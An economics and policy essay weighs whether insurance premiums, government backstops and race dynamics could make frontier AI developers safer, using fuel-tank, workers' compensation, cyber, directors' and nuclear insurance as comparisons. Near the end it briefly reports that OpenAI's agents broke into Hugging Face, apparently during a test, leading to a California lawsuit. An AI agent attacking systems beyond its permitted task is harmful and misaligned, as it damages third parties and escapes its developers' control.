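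In 2025 developers seemed to want more cover than they could get. EconoFact attributes this partly to their lack of profits, which left them dependent on insurance and investors' money to pay for lawsuits. Anthropic had raised only $32 billion in total when Semafor reported on the shortage that October. It now has about $264 billion of liquidity, so BP's reasoning applies to Anthropic much better than it did a year ago. OpenAI is still losing billions of dollars a quarter, so it has more reason than Anthropic to want insurance.

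The comparison becomes weaker for the largest disasters. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP paid more than $60 billion, mostly without outside insurance, and survived partly by selling oil fields and other assets that were still valuable to other companies. A disaster caused by Claude, however, could destroy demand for Anthropic's main product, and a loss the size of the $240 billion nuclear scenario would use up nearly all the company's liquidity. The spill is also a warning against relying on self-insurance for safety, because it happened even though BP had a strong financial reason to prevent it.

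If developers follow BP's example, they will buy cover for lawsuits of a few million dollars, and almost none will buy catastrophe cover. A law could create demand for catastrophe cover, but that is the part of the market where supply is smallest.

### What scarce capacity does to the price

Scarcity would make catastrophe cover expensive, but much of the extra cost would be the same for safe and unsafe developers. That part of the premium would not give developers a reason to be safer.

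Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of cover and has a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that uses all of it. Expected claims are $100 million a year. The insurer sets aside the full $10 billion, and the investors who supply it want 8% a year, or $800 million, on top of expected losses and the interest they could earn safely elsewhere. (Reti and Weil expect investors in AI catastrophe bonds to want an extra 8% to 12%.) Ignoring other expenses, the yearly premium is $900 million.

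If the developer then halves the risk, expected claims fall to $50 million. The insurer could still lose the whole $10 billion, so it sets aside just as much capital. If investors want the same return, the premium falls only to $850 million, a discount of less than 6%.

| Extra return investors want (assumed) | Premium before | Premium after halving the risk | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $900 million | $850 million | $50 million |
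| 12% | $1.3 billion | $1.25 billion | $50 million |

In this example, scarcer capital raises the premium by $400 million without increasing what the developer saves by making its model safer. If investors reduced the extra return they ask for in proportion to the risk, the first premium would fall by half, saving the developer $450 million. They might do this if they trusted evidence that the model was safer, but they ask for such high returns largely because they don't trust anyone's estimate of AI risk.

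The higher price could still discourage developers from releasing risky models at all. Trout argues that even premiums based on crude measures, such as a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems, can slow a race between developers by making them pay now for possible future damages. A $900 million premium would probably slow Anthropic very little, because it is 1.3% of the company's annualised revenue.

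Scarcity can also reward safety, because an insurer with $10 billion of cover to offer and five developers asking for it can choose the safest. That gives developers a reason to compete on safety, as long as they need the policy and the insurer can tell which of them is safest.

### What a government backstop would do

A government backstop is a promise to pay losses above a certain amount. Because it caps insurers' losses, it could lead them to sell cover they would otherwise refuse. Its effect on the premium depends on how much of the risk the government takes and how much it charges insurers for doing so.

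If the government covered all losses above $10 billion for free, the premium on the $200 billion policy from the case for compulsory cover would fall from $3.75 billion to $750 million, because claims on the first $10 billion account for a fifth of the policy's expected cost. Halving the chance of every loss would then save the developer $375 million a year, compared with almost $1.9 billion without the government's cover. A measure that prevented only the largest disasters, such as better protection against the theft of a dangerous model, might save it nothing. The developer would also bear none of the losses above $10 billion itself, unless it remained liable to the government for them.

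Even so, if insurers would never sell the $200 billion policy without help, a $750 million premium that is actually charged gives developers a stronger incentive than a larger premium that is not.

The government could recover its money afterwards, but who pays would depend on the method. Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury must recover some of its costs through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums, as Carpenter and colleagues explain. A similar rule for AI could make businesses such as bakeries and hotels pay for a developer's accident. Allen prefers the system for American nuclear power, in which each operator has its own cover, the whole industry shares the next part of the loss, and the government pays only after that. The July report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests about $500 million of private cover for AI, followed by an industry fund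 in the low tens of billions. Like a mutual, the fund would give developers a stake in one another's safety, but only for losses up to the size of the fund.

To give developers a reason to prevent still larger disasters, the government would have to charge riskier developers more for its promise. Officials would need to estimate how likely each developer was to cause a catastrophe, which private insurers have been reluctant to do.

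## Whether firms in other industries respond to premium differences

The calculations so far assume that a company takes a precaution whenever it saves more than it costs. Real companies may overlook such savings, especially when they are a tiny part of the budget. The clearest evidence that some companies respond to premium differences comes from American gas stations, which store fuel in underground tanks that can rust and leak.

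### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. An owner could buy at least $1 million of private cover or join a state fund that offered similar protection. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund. Such funds typically charged about $100 a year per tank and got most of their money from a tax on fuel. The fee was the same for a rusting steel tank as for a new fibreglass one.

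By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost much less for tanks that were unlikely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

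| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards for tanks were becoming stricter. But Michigan's yearly rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that comes to roughly 3,200 fewer leaks. At an average of $125,000 per cleanup, the state avoided about $400 million in costs.

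The premiums gave owners a reason to replace old tanks. In 2004 Zurich, a large insurer, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them immediately instead of a year later, while spending the money a year early would cost it about $2,700 in financing and lost interest. A new double-walled tank that would not corrode cost up to $3,000 more than a basic new tank, but it saved more than $5,300 in premiums over thirty years, in today's money.

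These sums were small for a business. Assuming a station had revenue of $1 million a year, $3,300 was only 0.3% of it. The saving still covered the cost of acting early, as the decision rule requires.

The same study shows why a premium can change how carefully firms operate without changing how many operate. Private insurance added about $1,000 to $3,000 a year to a typical station's costs. A site cost at least $100,000 to $200,000 to acquire and develop, so the added expense was too small to make a profitable station close. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites in operation fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open and removed old tanks, and the other half came from the leakiest stations closing sooner.

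The result warrants caution because only one state switched, so anything else that changed in Michigan around 1995 could have contributed. Michigan also had older tanks and more leaks at the start, which left more room for improvement. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, although Yin and colleagues consider this unlikely. Inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year, and an owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day.

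Some of the effect may also have come from insurers refusing cover rather than from price. In 1997 one insurer refused to cover a station with unprotected steel tanks from 1975. Two others charged it $3,800 and $5,610, compared with $825 and $1,320 for a station with new fibreglass tanks. The law required cover, so an owner refused by every insurer had to replace the tanks or close. The study cannot separate the effect of such refusals from that of the discounts.

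The comparison also makes private insurance look more effective because the state funds were such a poor alternative. Under them, an owner paid almost nothing for cover and got no reward for preventing a leak, so the switch to private insurance took Michigan's owners from almost no incentive to a substantial one. Anthropic already bears most of its own losses, so a safety discount would add a little to its existing incentive.

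Many of those owners were also judgment-proof, since one bad leak could cost more than all the profit a small station would ever make. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that fines did not make such firms careful enough. By contrast, a company with $264 billion of liquidity could easily pay an ordinary fine. Federal rules also let large fuel companies insure themselves if they passed a strict financial test, so the firms most like Anthropic did not have to pay an outside insurer's price.

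The risk of a tank leaking is also unusually easy to price, because the tank's age and material predict leaks well and an insurer can check both from records. At a small gas station, the owner who pays the premium probably chooses the tank too. At a frontier developer, the finance department pays the premium, while research and product teams decide how to test a model.

### Workplace injuries

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays American employees for injuries at work, whoever was at fault. Insurers adjust a large employer's premium to its own record of claims, so the employer saves money by preventing injuries. They adjust a small employer's premium much less, because a few years with few claims may only be luck.

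In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 survey of American households with federal data on workplace deaths to study how death rates varied with the benefits injured workers could claim. Generous benefits raise the premiums of dangerous employers, which gives them more reason to improve safety, but could also make workers less careful. The effect on employers seems to have been stronger. Moore and Viscusi estimate that the workplace death rate would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation.

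This evidence is less direct than the evidence from Michigan. Moore and Viscusi did not observe a state that abolished workers' compensation, so their 20% estimate extrapolates beyond their data. Places with generous benefits may also have been safer for other reasons. The estimate also does not separate the effect of price from that of the inspectors and safety engineers whom insurers sent into workplaces. Trout credits them with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945, although machinery and working practices also changed a great deal in that period.

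Regulation may explain less of the later improvement than one might expect. Kniesner and Leeth found little evidence that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had reduced accidents and diseases. They credit workers' compensation, lawsuits, public research into hazards, and the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous jobs, which they estimate at $210 billion a year. An employer that makes a job safer may therefore save on wages as well as insurance. A frontier developer saves nothing on wages by protecting strangers, who have no contract with it and cannot charge it for the risk.

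According to Moore and Viscusi, premiums substantially overstate what the insurance costs employers, because workers accept lower wages in return for better benefits. That makes the apparent effect on deaths more impressive, since it came from a net cost smaller than the premiums.

Workers' compensation covers employers of every size, so it is more relevant to Anthropic than the fuel-tank study is. The main obstacle to applying it to AI is that workplace injuries are far more common than AI catastrophes. If an employer with 10,000 workers cuts its injuries from 300 a year to 200, its insurer will see the improvement in the next year's claims. But if a frontier developer cuts its yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, its chance of getting through ten years without one rises only from 90% to 95%. The insurer could learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether the developer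 had become safer, so it would have to judge the developer's safety by inspecting its work.

### Why cyber insurers rarely reward good security

Cyber insurers have struggled to make that kind of judgment for two decades. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that AI insurers would do no better.

The cyber insurance market grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies disclose when they lost residents' personal information. Disclosure led to lawsuits, and companies bought insurance to pay for them. By 2012 the American government hoped that insurers would also improve security, and the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts to discuss how to expand the market. Insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. They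 could also update their terms every year, while a new regulation might take many years.

The market did expand, but most insurers still set their premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Better security usually earns no discount.

Schwarcz and Wolff trace this partly to missing data. Companies had no legal duty to report most attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. The available data also quickly became outdated, because attackers changed their methods when targets improved their defenses. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until it pays) surprised insurers.

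Insurers also struggled to tell how secure a customer was. They relied mainly on long questionnaires, which can't show whether a company has set up its protections properly. A company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication and forget that a few old accounts still work with only a password. A technical inspection would find those accounts, but Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and customers push for light checks. An insurer that asks for more may lose the sale to a competitor.

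An insurer that could inspect a firm perfectly would still be unsure how large a discount to offer, because insurers often lack good evidence about which protections prevent the most losses. Even their own claims files may not record what protections a victim had in place.

When ransomware attacks surged, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Where they raised premiums by the same amount for careful and careless companies, the increase gave neither group a reason to improve security.

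Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have worse versions of the same problems, because experts disagree even more about how to make AI systems safe. They allow for a few exceptions. Insurers may be able to price crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to count. Insurers already sell guarantees of how well an AI system will perform at some narrow tasks. Neither product covers the kind of accident that a frontier developer might cause.

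If they are right, raising the limit would not help. A $10 billion premium based only on Anthropic's revenue would give the company no more reason to be careful than the oil tax gives a shipping company. Their objection is therefore harder to answer than the sceptics' comparison of premiums with revenue, which weakens as the limit rises.

The cyber insurance market is weak evidence about how large companies respond to discounts, because insurers offered so few. It mainly shows that insurers may fail to create premium differences.

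Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve their information problem. They scan customers' systems continuously and now broadly agree on which protections to require, including endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack). Tech Policy Press also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. This success came from a condition of cover, so it supports the view that conditions matter more than price.

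Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study as a sign of how hard AI is to secure, but it could also support the optimists. Among the surveyed companies, 13% had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. If nearly all the victims lacked such a basic protection, insurers could do some good by requiring it, even without a sophisticated model of AI risk. Most frontier developers presumably have basic controls already, so the gain would be larger among their customers.

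The cyber market also gives some support to Trout's argument that crude premiums can slow a race between developers. Cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers predict total claims reasonably well from their customers' size and industry. But premiums based only on size and industry don't fall when a customer takes more care.

An external scan can find outdated software on a server, but it would reveal little about how a frontier developer tests its models. Trout says cloud providers helped cyber insurers because they already had much of the information insurers needed about customers. For AI, some of those providers have invested in Anthropic or build competing models, so they would have a conflict of interest in giving insurers information about developers.

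Both sides want more disclosure. Trout argues that once laws made it harder to hide breaches, insurers and their customers put more effort into preventing them. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require incident reports, audits and early tests, and they praise California's S.B. 53, which makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. The law limits the fine to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Anthropic earns the maximum fine in about eight minutes, so the law will have to work mainly by revealing information. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers, but a regulator can demand information without worrying that the company will take its business elsewhere.

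### Large companies and the insurance of their directors

Directors' and officers' insurance is a better test of how big companies behave, because almost every large listed American company buys it. In the 2000s, the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters (who set an insurer's terms), brokers, lawyers and the corporate managers who buy the policies.

Unlike most cyber insurers, these insurers tried to charge riskier customers more. They considered a company's culture and the character of its executives as well as formal rules. But they did not monitor the listed companies they insured or help them prevent lawsuits. Baker and Griffith found this surprising, since an insurer that prevented lawsuits would have fewer claims to pay.

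A hypothetical example suggests why the premium alone might have little effect. A company with revenue of $10 billion pays $5 million a year for the insurance, and its insurer would charge 20% less if the company were better run. The saving would be $1 million a year, or 0.01% of revenue. An executive whose pay depends on the share price might gain several million dollars by hiding bad news for a few months. The shareholders pay the premium, so the executive loses almost nothing when it rises.

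Interviews can't measure how much a premium changes a company's behaviour, so this research does not prove that the discounts failed. But it is a worrying sign for using premiums to influence frontier developers, whose leaders also hold valuable shares and don't pay the premiums themselves. Insurers in this market had large customers, a reason to prevent lawsuits and some idea of which companies were risky, yet they did little to supervise their customers.

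### Price, peers and regulators in nuclear power

American nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in the size of the possible disaster. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage. Most American reactors belong to large electricity companies, which must carry insurance by law.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of cover for harm to the public. Operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. In 2025 the average premium was about $1.5 million per site, and $1.1 million for sites with one reactor. If an accident costs more than $500 million, every operator in the country must help pay the excess, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors.

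With 95 reactors in the scheme, the second layer provides $15.0 billion, for a total of $15.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) adds that a 5% surcharge could raise the assessment to $165.9 million per reactor. Even with the surcharge, the money would cover less than a tenth of the damage from an accident as costly as Fukushima.

The premium is small relative to both the cover it buys and a reactor's revenue. At $1.5 million for $500 million of cover, the rate on line is 0.3%, far below the 5% assumed for Anthropic in the base case. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts for 90% of the year and sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour would have annual revenue of about $315 million, and a $1.1 million premium is 0.35% of that.

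A plant's inspection results can affect this price. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that sells the cover, sends engineers to the plants. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, the engineers evaluate risks "for underwriting and rating purposes" and recommend improvements. But there have been too few accidents for the insurers to calculate the right difference in premiums statistically, so they have to rely on underwriters' judgment, as a draft of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 report to Congress explains.

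The discount could not be worth much in any case. If a good inspection halved the premium for a site with one reactor, the owner would save $550,000 a year, about what the assumed reactor earns in 14 hours at full power. The regulator can order a plant to shut down, and a month without electricity sales would cost about $29 million, more than the discount would save in fifty years.

The history of the premiums also suggests that price was not the main influence on nuclear operators. Premiums rose only modestly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in the history of American nuclear power. After Fukushima, American Nuclear Insurers did not change its premiums, while the regulator imposed new safety measures.

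Part of the reason is that liability was a small share of what Three Mile Island cost. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, while the cleanup cost about $973 million. The regulator now requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for cleaning up a damaged site, so the liability premium understates what operators pay for insurance. The cleanup cost also gave operators a strong financial reason, separate from liability, to avoid accidents.

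*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* supports Trout's view that insurers had judged the risk better than the government. However, insurers can judge the average reactor's risk correctly without knowing which reactors are safer than average, which they would need to know to justify a discount.

The expected cost of the $158 million assessment is small. The draft report estimates a 5% chance over ten years of an accident that damages a reactor's core, apparently for the whole industry. If every such accident led to the full assessment, the average cost would be about $790,000 a year per reactor. The true figure is probably much lower, because the Three Mile Island accident damaged a core but its claims never reached the second layer. An operator with one reactor also has little control over the assessment, which may come from an accident at any of the other 94 reactors, though it can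 insist that their operators be careful.

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the institute, so a company must accept inspection by its peers to get cover. In one case that Trout recounts, the institute told a company's board and the regulator that the company's executives had ignored warnings. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

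That threat was probably far more persuasive to an executive than a discount. It also depended on the regulator, whose knowledge of the warnings put pressure on the board. Trout credits the success of the industry's self-regulation to shared insurance, peer pressure, a common dependence on fragile public trust, and the constant threat of government action, but does not list cheaper premiums for safer plants. In a later article, Trout says that serious safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". Insurers' inspections and risk models may deserve that credit, but the evidence does not show how much of the improvement would have happened without them.

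Charging a frontier developer the nuclear premium would achieve little. Anthropic's sales reach $1.5 million in about 12 minutes and $158 million in less than a day. To match the second layer of nuclear cover, five developers would each have to owe $3 billion, or about 16 days of Anthropic's sales. The inspections and peer pressure are more promising. But the nuclear operators who accept them need a licence to run a reactor, whereas frontier developers need no such licence to train or release a model in the United States.

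### How the cases compare

The table sets the size of each saving beside the cost of the precaution, where the evidence allows it.

| Case | Firms | Premium differential | Cost of the safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Many small gas stations | About $3,300 for replacing three old tanks a year early, or 0.3% of revenue (revenue assumed) | About $2,700 | Leaks fell by 23% of the starting rate more than in Illinois |
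| Workers' compensation | All sizes | Varies with claims; no single figure | Varies | Death rate would be over 20% higher without it (estimate) |
| Cyber | All sizes | Often none for better security | Varies | Little reward for security; some required protections spread |
| Directors and officers | Large listed companies | $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue (assumed) | Unknown | Insurers priced risk but did not monitor |
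| Nuclear liability | Mostly large electricity companies | $0.55 million, or 0.17% of revenue (assumed) | Unknown | Safety improved greatly, but price was probably a minor cause |

Only the fuel-tank study measures both the saving and the cost of the precaution, but it is also the least informative about rich companies. None of the other cases shows a large company changing its behaviour because of a premium differential alone. Workers' compensation comes closest, since it covers large employers and seems to have saved lives, but the accidents involved happen often enough to change an employer's premium the following year.

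This evidence does not prove that large companies ignore discounts. Cyber insurers usually offered no discount, and no insurer seems to have settled the question by offering a very large company a substantial saving for a specific precaution. A saving of 0.3% of revenue, the share in the fuel-tank example, would be about $220 million a year for Anthropic, more than seventy times the $3 million discount in the base case.

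Even a small saving might somewhat affect a decision if it reached the people making it. A gas station owner pays the whole premium, and so notices when a new tank lowers it. A developer could create a similar incentive by charging each product team for its share of the insurance bill and letting the team keep any discount it earned.

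## Whether the value of moving first outweighs any premium saving

A gas station in Michigan could replace its old tanks without losing many customers to the station across the road, but a frontier developer that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. That loss counts towards C, the cost of the safety measure in the decision rule.

### A game with two developers

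In a simple model, two developers compete for a prize V, the present value of all the profit they will make from frontier AI. Each chooses to be fast or careful. They split V equally if they make the same choice; otherwise, the fast one takes an extra share δ of V from the careful one. A careful developer also saves S, the present value of its future premium discounts.

The table shows what one developer gets if V is $1 trillion and δ is 1%. Both numbers are assumptions, though V is well below Anthropic and OpenAI's combined valuation of $2.75 trillion.

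| The developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $500 billion + S | $490 billion + S |
| Fast | $510 billion | $500 billion |

Whatever its rival does, a developer makes more money by being careful only if the premium saving S exceeds δV, which is $10 billion. If S is smaller, both developers rush. Each then gets $500 billion, the same share of V as if both had been careful, but their models are riskier.

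At an assumed discount rate of 10%, a saving of $1 billion a year for ever has a present value of $10 billion. The base case's $3 million annual discount is worth $30 million, which would outweigh the value of moving first only if δ were below 0.003%. Both figures assume that the saving is permanent, but an insurer can change its prices every year, and a precaution taken for one model may earn no discount once another model replaces it. A saving that lasted only three years would have to be about $4 billion a year to be worth the same $10 billion.

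A large premium does not discourage rushing if both developers pay it whatever they do. A premium of $5 billion a year forever would reduce every figure in the table by $50 billion, and a developer would still gain $10 billion by rushing.

A condition of cover can change developers' decisions even without a premium saving as large as the gain from moving first. Suppose the law requires cover and no insurer will provide it until a model has passed certain tests. Neither developer can then skip the tests to release sooner, so neither loses any of V to the other, and they bear only the work of testing and the delay. But this works only if the condition binds both developers. If one developer's insurer is stricter than its rival's, that developer loses $10 billion, and a foreign competitor outside the law could take customers from both.

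The game leaves out accidents, which give developers another reason to slow down. If rushing adds a 2% chance of a disaster that wipes out the developer, the expected loss is about $10 billion, which cancels the gain from rushing even without insurance. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1% will still rush. An insurer might have a better estimate, but a liability premium would not include this loss, because the developer does not owe anyone damages for its own lost future profits.

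### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

If two teams know each other's capability, and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, a team that leads by 0.2 will choose a safety level of only 0.2 and accept an 80% chance of disaster. At any higher level, the other team could overtake it by taking no precautions. If the teams minded losing only half as much, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.4.

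Their race model has no insurers, but one is easy to add. Suppose a team that overtakes by cutting corners must also pay extra premiums worth 1% of the prize, or $10 billion for a $1 trillion prize. The leader can then raise its safety level from 0.20 to 0.21 before the other team finds it worthwhile to overtake. In the two-developer game, the same sum was just enough to make both developers careful. The results differ because cutting corners gains a team 1% of the prize in the game and potentially all of it in the race.

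Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that adding teams, or giving teams more information about one another's capabilities, tends to make the race more dangerous. A mutual insurer could therefore add to the danger, since engineers who review a rival's accident would probably also learn how advanced its models are.

A later model offers slightly more support for equal premiums. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between performance and safety, and examines what happens when computing becomes more expensive. When the developers are alike, the higher price makes them safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A premium charged at the same rate on every unit of computing would work in much the same way, so it could reduce risk even without a discount for careful developers. The model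 doesn't establish whether performance does grow faster than safety, which is an empirical question.

How well either model describes frontier AI depends on whether the winner takes nearly everything. Trout thinks developers are in an "existential race to capture market share", which skews their research spending. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If that is right, a small lead could grow, and δ could be much larger than 1%. But rivals have often copied a new model's abilities within a few months. If they can keep doing so, most of the lead disappears and δ could be much smaller.

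### What developers do when safety costs time

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that pauses for security can delay revenue and harm its competitive position, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). In the final version, it also warns that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Such warnings are routine, but Anthropic had an actual example. It had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

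On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Radar Digital says the prospectus gave neither a date nor a model name for the delay it mentioned, so this may or may not be the same one. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It postponed some product launches as well, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026).

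The delay is good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes give up a lot for safety, but because no insurer seems to have asked for it, it is poor evidence that a premium discount would have the same effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. A chief executive has good reason to describe the company that way. The timing was also convenient, because Anthropic's shares had begun trading only eleven days earlier, after a public offering that raised more money than any before it.

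In the same essay, Amodei calls for laws that would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In terms of the game, he is asking for a binding condition. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. A month later, Anthropic did slow down alone, but only by six weeks, and it asked the government to slow everyone at the same time.

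Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices, and Amodei thinks a company has more of this kind of influence when it is ahead. A developer that believes this will expect falling behind to harm safety as well as profit, so it would want a larger premium discount before slowing down.

Other releases give mixed evidence of how much developers value moving first. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would "pull up some releases". That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers got with new models from months to days. But in July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released it in August. The company probably lost little money by waiting, since the model was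 free. Rushing it would have been unusually risky because a company can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

Anthropic has also lost business over a safety policy unrelated to speed. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. No plausible insurance discount for safety would have compensated Anthropic for losing the federal government as a customer.

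### What falling behind has cost

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of what falling behind costs. Revenue grew 45% over the previous quarter. Combined with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, that figure implies about $4.6 billion in the first quarter and $11.7 billion in the second, so growth had slowed from roughly 150%. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

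A developer that releases a model late is in a similar position because it has to sell its old model against a rival's new one. If weaker models took ten percentage points off Anthropic's growth, they cost it about $1.2 billion in sales that quarter. Nobody knows the actual number. Price cuts alone account for about five points, and Mowshowitz also mentions Anthropic's data retention rules and a possible summer lull in demand.

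Investors' reactions suggest a larger cost. According to Mowshowitz, prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on the third-quarter news, even though traders already knew its models had been struggling. At the later offering price, 4% of the company is $60 billion, or six times δV in the game. Some of that fall must reflect worries about the whole industry's growth and costs, so it is a poor measure of how much a single late release would cost.

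On the other hand, investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for the pretraining delay described in its prospectus. Its shares opened 34% above the offering price, according to EconoTimes. Investors may have thought the delay was short enough to ignore, or they may have hardly noticed it because the company's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

### How caution can pay

Slowing down can also bring in money (B in the decision rule) or prevent losses (ΔR). For example, Amodei describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is a founder's anecdote with no figures, but it is plausible for recruitment because a few researchers can make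 a large difference to a model.

The evidence that customers reward safety is weaker. OpenAI's revenue still rose by nearly 50% in the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its annualised revenue then stayed flat through October and November, but there is no sign that the attack caused this. Business customers may care much more about whether a model leaks their data than about whether it attacks another company during a test.

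Developers also partly share a reputation. Trout points out that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. A careful developer could therefore lose customers because of a careless one. A developer that prevents such an accident protects its rivals' sales as well as its own, so it has too little reason to pay for prevention.

Lawsuits fall more directly on the company that caused the harm. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which would make it a public nuisance under state law. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices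 and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The demand for profits may be less of a threat than it sounds, because OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Bonta would have to show that particular practices made money even though the company as a whole did not. A court order could matter more. If a judge made OpenAI prove that its test environments were secure before it trained another model, a company that had saved weeks by neglecting security might lose months, and the risk of delay would become a reason to be careful.

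Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants damages, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. At the maximum rate, a million violations would cost $10 billion, which equals the gain from rushing in the game. ChatGPT has enough users that a million violations is conceivable, but a court may define a violation narrowly or reject the case. The lawsuit also names Altman personally, so the person who decides when to release a model may have to pay, which is not true of an insurance premium.

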